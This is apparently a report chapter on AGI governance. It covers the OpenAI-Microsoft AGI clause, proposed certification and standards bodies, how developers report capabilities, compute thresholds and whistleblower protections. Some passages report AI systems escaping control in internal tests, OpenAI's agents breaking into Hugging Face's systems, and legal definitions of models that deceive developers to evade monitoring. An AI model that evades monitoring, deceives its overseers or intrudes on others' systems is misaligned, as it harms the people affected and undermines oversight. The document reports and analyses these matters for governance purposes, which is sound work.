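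This is a good reply to the third premise, as long as everyone remembers which definition they chose. Narayanan and Kapoor could still ask why the government should call its threshold "AGI" when "able to do 60% of office work" would be clearer. The name "AGI" also has associations that the chosen definition may not justify. A company could define AGI as breadth alone, truthfully announce that AGI had arrived, and leave most of its audience believing that a machine could now do anything a person can.

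## Who certifies a claim of AGI

Someone has to decide whether a system meets a definition of AGI, even when the definition was chosen for a clear purpose. For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreements under which valuable rights, and later payments, depended on that decision.

### Microsoft's AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", which implied that AGI itself would stay outside the deal. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and Aguilera Briones reconstruct how the terms changed:

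| Date | How the companies would decide | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI would decide, according to public reports | Microsoft's licence |
| 2023 | AGI reportedly meant systems able to make about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's licence |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent expert panel would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
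| April 2026 | Not stated | No payments, and nothing else that the companies have disclosed |

The $100 billion figure comes from documents OpenAI gave investors, which The Information reported on in December 2024. It was roughly the most profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. The threshold made commercial sense because Microsoft would keep its licence until OpenAI had systems able to earn investors that amount, but it was a poor definition of AGI because a narrow, very profitable product could meet it.

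According to OpenAI (2025), once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft and sell programmers access to its models through other companies' clouds. Microsoft would lose its right to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, a right that would otherwise last until 2030. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one.

Each company also had reasons to want the opposite. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so each dollar that OpenAI stopped paying it might have added up to 27 cents to the value of Microsoft's shares. A declaration would also have lifted limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. Aguilera Briones notes that announcing AGI could help OpenAI raise money but might attract regulation.

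The 2025 announcement did not name the panel's members or the definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The payments therefore no longer depend on whether AGI has been reached. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

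The companies did not explain the change, and Aguilera Briones warns against guessing their motives. But the new terms depend on dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check, rather than on an event that the companies might have disputed. They could make this change because both had signed the contract. A country that copied a company's definition of AGI into its own laws would have no say when the company revised it.

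In 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence, but he withdrew the lawsuit before the court decided. Legislators can avoid having to decide whether a model is AGI by choosing a trigger that is easier to check. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and it has stricter rules for those with high revenue, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. A regulator can establish both computing use and revenue from a company's records.

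### Standards, tests and verdicts

Certification is an organisation's formal statement that something meets a stated standard. It involves three jobs, which different organisations can do. For a fire door, a standards committee might specify that it must hold back flames for 30 minutes, a laboratory would burn a sample, and a certification company would review the results and put its mark on the product.

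Nobody has yet set a standard for AGI, run the tests and given the verdict. Under the 2025 contract, OpenAI and Microsoft set the standard and the panel would have given the verdict, but the companies did not say who would run the tests. ARC Prize writes its own tests, runs them and publishes verified scores, but it has declined to certify any model as AGI. The AGI Society published an assessment of Astra that relied mostly on other people's tests.

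Aguilera Briones's framework, called DAF-AGI, includes a governance audit that asks five questions about any definition. These are its answers for two definitions, with a few details updated:

| Question | OpenAI's charter | ARC Prize's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | OpenAI | Chollet and the nonprofit foundation he co-founded |
| Who has an interest in the verdict? | OpenAI, which could benefit from declaring AGI or from delaying | The foundation, which benefits when people use its benchmarks |
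| Who certifies that a system meets it? | Nobody has the job | The foundation verifies scores but does not certify AGI |
| Can outsiders check or appeal? | No | Partly, because anyone can enter its competitions, but the foundation designs the tasks |
| Who can revise it? | OpenAI, with no published procedure | The foundation, which numbers its versions and explains changes publicly |

The audit deliberately produces no score, because a definition isn't wrong just because someone has a stake in it. The audit is most useful for finding gaps. The charter's main problem, for example, is that it has no judge to apply it, rather than a biased one.

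The answers depend on how thoroughly the auditor looks. Aguilera Briones did the audit alone, and nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same answers. The entry for ARC Prize leaves out that Chollet and his co-founder Mike Knoop also started Ndea, a company that aims to build AGI, in 2025. They could therefore have to judge their own company's model or a competitor's.

ARC Prize revised its testing in 2026 by adding the Provider Adapter harness. The change greatly raised Astra's score, but the foundation still reports the Standard score, so readers can judge the effect. By contrast, outsiders might never find out if OpenAI changed how it interpreted "most economically valuable work".

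### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund it and must belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can change its rules. Google DeepMind would be among the companies reviewed by the proposed AI body.

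His proposal covers these points:

- **Board:** It would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.
- **Funding:** Most of it would come from the industry, to pay for skilled staff and large-scale testing.
- **Scope:** The body would set benchmark thresholds, and any model that met them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from. Other models would be exempt.
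- **Tests:** Evaluators would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own private ones.
- **Powers:** Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

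Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, but his standards body would not certify AGI. Passing its review would mean a model was safe enough to release. The "Frontier-class" label is closer to a certificate of general ability, but the body would keep moving the threshold as models improved. The label would therefore show that a model was among the strongest of its time, not that it had reached human level.

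Thomas, who had suggested a FINRA-style body in April, fills in some of the missing details in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Companies that disputed a finding could appeal to the body's board, then to the government supervisor, then to a federal court. The supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. If the industry body failed to write a rule, the supervisor could write it instead, giving companies a reason to act first. Thomas would also apply the tests to models companies use only internally, whereas Hassabis ties his review to release.

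### Capture

The companies under review would pay for the review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to credit ratings, where companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. That arrangement damaged public trust in the agencies during the 2008 financial crisis.

A false certificate is more likely if a company can choose its certifier. Suppose a system that isn't AGI has a 10% chance of passing any one evaluator's test by luck, and the evaluators' errors are independent. A company that tries five evaluators and publicises only the passes has a 41% chance of getting at least one certificate (1 − 0.9⁵). If a certificate required passes from at least three of the five, the chance would be about 0.9%.

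FINRA's own record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. A consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules.

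The make-up of the board offers some protection against industry influence. FINRA's has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas would also require each new independent member to win majority support from both groups. To weaken the link between a company's payments and its influence, he would raise the money through a levy on providers of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further by barring AI companies from funding the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while letting them pay for shared testing equipment. Protecting the definitions seems the better priority, since a biased standard would affect every test based on it, while a second laboratory can catch a badly run test.

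The head of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would protect most start-ups, but only until they became serious rivals. Thomas would therefore let the government supervisor, not the companies, decide which developers the rules cover.

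### Speed and national bias

Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Even a body set up that fast would struggle to keep its tests current, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% within six months of its launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later, so a 30-day review would have taken up roughly two-fifths of that gap. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a certificate based on one round of testing fails when the system keeps changing.

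Reviewing every version would slow releases, but reviewing only major versions would let companies avoid review by labelling large changes as minor updates. One compromise would be to review a new version whenever a quick private test showed that the model's abilities had changed by more than a set amount.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts voluntary standards as a pragmatic start. But Kahn reports that he also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards, and a clear route to mandatory rules.

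Under Thomas's plan, the body would be American, and foreign companies would have to follow its rules in the US market but could not vote on them or sit on the board. Thomas defends this as normal, since foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they did not write. He also argues that foreign nationals couldn't get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies fund.

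Other countries might follow the panel's decisions anyway. Kahn points out that many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration to decide whether a medicine is safe. But they would be less likely to accept a verdict on AGI than one on a medicine. Regulators in different countries broadly agree on what it means for a drug to work, while a panel that judged AGI by performance at American office jobs would be choosing a definition of AGI as well as applying it.

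### Rival plans

Sam Altman proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as an international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. The US would lead the forum, but other governments would have a formal role.

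*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) rejects self-regulation. Under its plan, US government agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and specify safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Government control would reduce the companies' influence over the standard but give more power to the party in office. Like Hassabis's plan, the framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, not general intelligence.

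The Trump administration considered a body modeled on FINRA but did not create one. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to proceed on their own. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

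The new body would set rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and accrediting outside auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers either. Without a government supervisor, it would lack what makes FINRA's rules binding, so a company that disliked a verdict could presumably leave.

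### Institutions that already test or audit AI

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government bodies that test frontier models. They belong to an international network that launched in 2024 with ten founding members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The think tank CEPA points out that such institutes have national security information that AI companies lack, which helps them judge whether a model's advice on weapons is actually dangerous. It also warns that companies could face a confusing patchwork of standards if each government develops its own.

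CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic. Excluding former employees of AI companies reduces conflicts of interest, but it also rules out many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Thomas estimates that hiring a skilled AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year.

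Formal standards committees work more slowly and do not test models. In 2022, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a vocabulary for AI. It defines AGI as a system that performs a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, but doesn't specify the tasks or what counts as satisfactory, so a laboratory couldn't test a model against it. Companies can get certificates for meeting another of the committee's standards, ISO/IEC 42001, but these cover how an organisation manages AI, not what its models can do.

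Third-party evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI publish measurements but do not certify claims of AGI. To test unreleased models, they depend on the developers' cooperation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result may therefore worry about losing access to the next model.

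Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any US state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors with a legal right to inspect a company depend less on its goodwill, though they may still depend on its fees.

### Certifying generality

Most of these institutions deal with safety, which requires different evidence from generality. An examiner who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon has enough evidence to demand safeguards, but finding that a model can learn new games establishes only one part of generality. The examiner must still test memory, planning, social understanding and everything else in the definition. A safety review also can't replace a test of generality, because a model can fail the review for being too capable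 or pass it because it can do very little.

| Institution | What it could certify now | What it would need to certify generality |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | Some dangerous abilities and safeguards | A mandate, a definition and a human comparison group |
| ISO's AI committee | Nothing itself, but others certify against its standards | A definition precise enough to test |
| METR and Epoch AI | Performance on their own tasks | Much broader tasks and guaranteed access |
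| ARC Prize | Scores on learning unfamiliar puzzles and games | Tests of most other human skills |
| Illinois's auditors | Probably developers' compliance with safety rules | A different legal purpose and different expertise |
| The labs' planned authority | Nothing yet | Independence from the companies that own the models |

ARC Prize comes closest to being able to certify AGI, because it already has a definition of AGI, private tests and human baselines. But its games cover only a small share of the skills in that definition. Government institutes might be better placed to run a broad test like the one Burnell and colleagues propose, because they can keep tasks secret and don't sell models. But they would need to recruit hundreds of people to take the same tests, and their governments have more urgent uses for the staff.

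A credible certificate would probably require several organisations. A publicly funded committee could write the definition, at least three evaluators could run the tests, and a panel with no financial ties to AI companies could give the verdict. The certificate should name the exact model, harness and date, because Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 changed so much with its memory software. It should also allow a verdict of "undetermined", which would have been right for Astra under half of the definitions and tests in the comparison above.

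The remaining obstacle is a lack of demand for certification. Governments need to know whether a model is dangerous, and employers need to know whether it can do a particular job, but neither needs to know whether it is AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft once had the strongest financial reason to settle that question, but since April 2026 no payment between them has depended on the answer.

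## How developers report capabilities and who collects the evidence

A certifier can judge only the models it can access. A company may use a model itself before releasing it publicly, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. If a company's strongest model is deployed only internally, public benchmarks measure weaker ones, and a system could meet a definition of AGI for months before anyone outside the company knew.

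### Models kept inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that it called only "Model 2". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz adds that Model 2 might be too specialised or too dangerous to sell.

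The charts Kaplan published in December include three more internal models, from August, September and November, one of which may be Model 2. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's perplexity figures also include an unreleased model from November.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future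 frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but one piece of evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. Keeping a model internal does stop criminals from renting it, but the company's own agents still run it on the company's computers, and outside researchers can't look for its faults.

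Independent tests mostly miss these models. The capability results that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, for example, cover only public ones.

### Voluntary reporting

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from documents that companies choose to publish. A system card describes how a developer tested a model, what it found and which safeguards it added. Companies also publish safety frameworks that set their thresholds for extra precautions. The company usually decides what to test and how much to report.

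Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, designed a more systematic arrangement. Three of its ten authors worked on it at Google DeepMind, so it partly reflects what a developer might accept. Each kind of information goes to different people:

| Information | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Upcoming training runs, computing power, training methods, general capabilities | Government only |
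| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous abilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

A developer receives other companies' reports only if it contributes its own. Kolt and colleagues call this reciprocity, and it gives companies a reason to join. Independent experts from universities and civil society also advise the government on what to ask for.

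Differential disclosure means giving different recipients different amounts of information. Suppose a model helps a user break into a hospital's network. The company that built the model would describe the attack to other developers so that they could check their own models, but would not tell them how it built the model. Even within government, a company might send evidence about biological weapons to one agency and not to others.

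Companies also fear for their reputations, so other developers and the experts could receive some reports without the company's name, though the government would still get it. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may be able to identify the company from the tests a report describes. This is a serious weakness because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

Their third device resembles a bond. Each developer pays a sum before joining and gets the money back in instalments as long as it takes part in good faith. If a company paid $10 million and recovered $2 million a year, it would have $10 million at stake in the first year but only $2 million in the fifth. The incentive would therefore shrink as the company's models became more capable, unless the company had to keep topping up the bond. Someone would also have to decide what counts as good faith.

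The design works better for safety questions than for questions about AGI. Information about a model's ability to write malware would reach rival developers and independent experts, but information about its ability to learn a new job in a week might reach only the government.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Developers do not always publish a system card when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter equivalent, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither case shows that the company skipped its tests.

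Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 is a better example, since no release required the company to mention it. The risk report that disclosed it appeared on 14 August but described the situation on 15 July. Mowshowitz says that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

METR's published report on research speed-up at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was less open. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk.

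This is differential disclosure in practice. Readers get a conclusion from people who saw the evidence, which is more than a company's own assurance, but they can't check the reasoning. In Kolt and colleagues' design, a government agency would also receive the full version.

A promised report is also less useful if it makes few claims that anyone could prove wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify. They publish scores on tests of alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend), but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that people are discussing auditing without having agreed on what auditors would check.

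Anthropic has since started to report three measurements: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders can use these figures to follow the company over time, but they could compare it with other developers only if those developers published the same figures. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

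### What the law requires

Laws have begun to replace some of these promises with duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same developers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
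| What they publish | A report at each release, plus a safety framework from large developers | The same | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |
| What they send to officials | Incidents; large developers also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Incidents; large developers also file contact and ownership details | Safety framework, report on each model, serious incidents |
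| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |

The two American laws have the same requirements for safety frameworks and release reports, and the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Large developers must include the results of their risk assessments in the release report and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

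*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies speed as the main difference. New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and charges them a share of the cost of administering this, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's new office can accept federal rules on incidents in place of its own, so a company might not have to report the same event twice if Congress passed a similar law.

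The release reports leave out models that developers use only internally. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a developer in California must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A model like Model 2, which its developer never releases, would never need one. California partly fills this gap with the summaries on internal use, which large developers send to a state office every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. But those summaries are not sent to the public and cover catastrophic risk, so they would not tell the public how capable a model was. The EU's duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market.

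The definition of an incident leaves another gap. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists, among other things, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to run gentler tests, but it means some of the internal test failures that Mills's sources described might not be reportable.

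These duties depend on computing power, revenue and risk, so a company could build a system that met every definition of AGI and have no duty to announce it. The company would have to report the system's dangers if the system was large enough to fall under the rules.

### What a compute threshold misses

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed this in December and said it was true even of some models that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same statement to Kaplan.

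A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text. A model that uses 400 billion parameters at a time and learns from 40 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

just under the American threshold. With 42 trillion tokens it would be just over, though nobody would notice the difference in use.

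The threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year. California's law would require a release report for this year's model but not for next year's.

McCandlish's statement doesn't prove that most Claude models fall outside the law. He was describing single training runs, while California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including work on top of an earlier model, so the total for some models could exceed 10²⁶ operations. His "most" also allows for exceptions. A single model above that threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, which must have a safety framework if its revenue is high enough. It might avoid having to report on each smaller model, but it publishes system cards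 for its models anyway. This reporting gap matters more for a secretive company with equally efficient methods.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as in Europe, would cover more of these models, along with some that are well behind the frontier. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it, which is more flexible but makes disputes more likely. It would be simpler to keep using compute to decide which companies the law covers, then require each of them to report on its most capable model, whatever its size and whether or not the public can use it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

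### A clearinghouse for evidence

Even complete reports would be hard to use if each company sent a different kind to a different office. An evidence clearinghouse is a body that collects, standardises and shares test results and reports from many sources. For claims about AGI it would have four jobs:

- Set common formats, so that every score comes with its harness, reasoning setting, cost and date.
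- Keep private test questions, and run them on each company's models under the same conditions.
- Take confidential reports of incidents, near misses and unexpected abilities.
- Publish what it can, with names and dangerous details removed.

Commercial aviation shows why the third job matters. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

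The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. That protection is probably the most useful part to copy for AI, since Kolt and colleagues expect fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from reporting and even from testing thoroughly. They suggest a legal safe harbour for companies that take part, with penalties for those that misreport.

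Several organisations already do part of the work for AI:

| Organisation | What it contributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | More than 2,000 public reports of harm by 2024 | Near misses, anticipated risks and internal models |
| ARC Prize | Private games, verified scores and costs | Tests of most other abilities |
| Epoch AI | One scale for scores from many benchmarks | Incident reports and a human baseline |
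| California's Office of Emergency Services | Confidential incident reports, with anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Results on general capability |

Combining them would be complicated. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands, but a clearinghouse with reports from five AI companies could do little to hide which company sent each one. To test an unreleased model, the clearinghouse must either send its questions to the company's servers, where the company could see them, or hold a copy of a model worth billions of dollars, which would make it a target for thieves. Running the test on a sealed computer at the company, with staff from both sides present, would reduce both risks.

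In 2023 Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a global AI observatory that would keep a standardised incident database and a register of important AI systems, and publish regular analysis. The United Nations agreed in 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI. The panel can help governments agree on what published evidence means, but it can't make a company reveal an internal model. An observatory would depend on national laws for its data, and governments might withhold data they considered useful to their armed forces.

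### Preparing for a disputed claim

Governments may have to act on a claim of AGI before anyone has verified it. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, research and industry met at the US Capitol to discuss how to prepare. Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) gives six policy options based on the meeting, which its participants did not necessarily endorse:

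1. Define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research or acting alone for long periods, and list warning signs.
2. Give the government its own capacity to test models and set safety standards.
3. Plan for emergencies and rehearse them.
4. Create trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents and worrying behaviour without fear of unclear or punitive responses.
5. Set up a coordination hub across agencies, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.
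6. Work more closely with allies, especially those that supply AI hardware.

The fourth and fifth options together would come close to a clearinghouse, though it would serve officials instead of the public. The first option is harder than it looks because speakers at the meeting described AGI in different ways. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as "deception machines" that would leave governments unsure what is true, and a third as a system that can "automate the process of automation". Each description would give an agency a different warning sign to watch for: software output, the spread of convincing falsehoods, or the speed of AI research. The agency would do better to track all three separately than to choose one as the definition of AGI.

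RAND has rehearsed such emergencies in two-hour exercises in which 10 to 16 people play the president's national security advisers. By late 2025 it had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. The players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because its model has crossed a performance threshold that the company says represents AGI.

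The players had to judge whether the claim was true, and their advice depended on what they thought the claim meant. How fast they wanted to act depended on how much time they believed they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted an aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

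The definition of AGI mattered much less in another scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which a cyberattack takes control of vehicles, drones and power systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that in all four runs, the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. When they blamed China, they wanted to deter it from moving on Taiwan, but when they blamed an AI agent outside anyone's control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Definitions therefore seem to matter most when the emergency is the claim of AGI itself, and less when people are already dealing with damage.

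These exercises reveal what officials would want to know, but they are weaker evidence of whether a definition of AGI changes the advice players give. Players brought their own definitions, and someone who already feared China may have preferred one that made AGI sound urgent. RAND could test this by giving half the groups one written definition and the other half another, then comparing their advice.

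## Whistleblower channels

When a company keeps its strongest model internal, its own staff may be the only people who know what the model can do. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that technical teams working directly with a model are the first to learn of new risks. Staff may also know that a published result is misleading, for example because it was the best of many runs.

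A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies usually depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. An employee can report to someone inside the company, such as a manager or a compliance team, or to a regulator or another public authority. Most laws protect these reports more strongly than reports to the press, partly because officials can keep a company's secrets while they investigate.

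*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six ways for countries to check one another's compliance with AI rules. Such programmes need no new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 100 people know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If only five people know, it is about 10%.

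### Disputes at OpenAI

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

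A dispute in October 2026 concerned what staff may tell outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) connects the allegations to work with an external evaluation organisation. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, reports that Korbak had been a contact for evaluators investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

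The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told he had lost the company's trust by talking too much to outside safety organisations.

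Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But the case exposes a gap in California's AI law, which doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. An employee who told an evaluator about a serious danger could have less protection than one who told the state's attorney general.

### What the law covers

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees are protected only when they report a suspected violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include everyone who works on information security, or it might include only part of a safety team.

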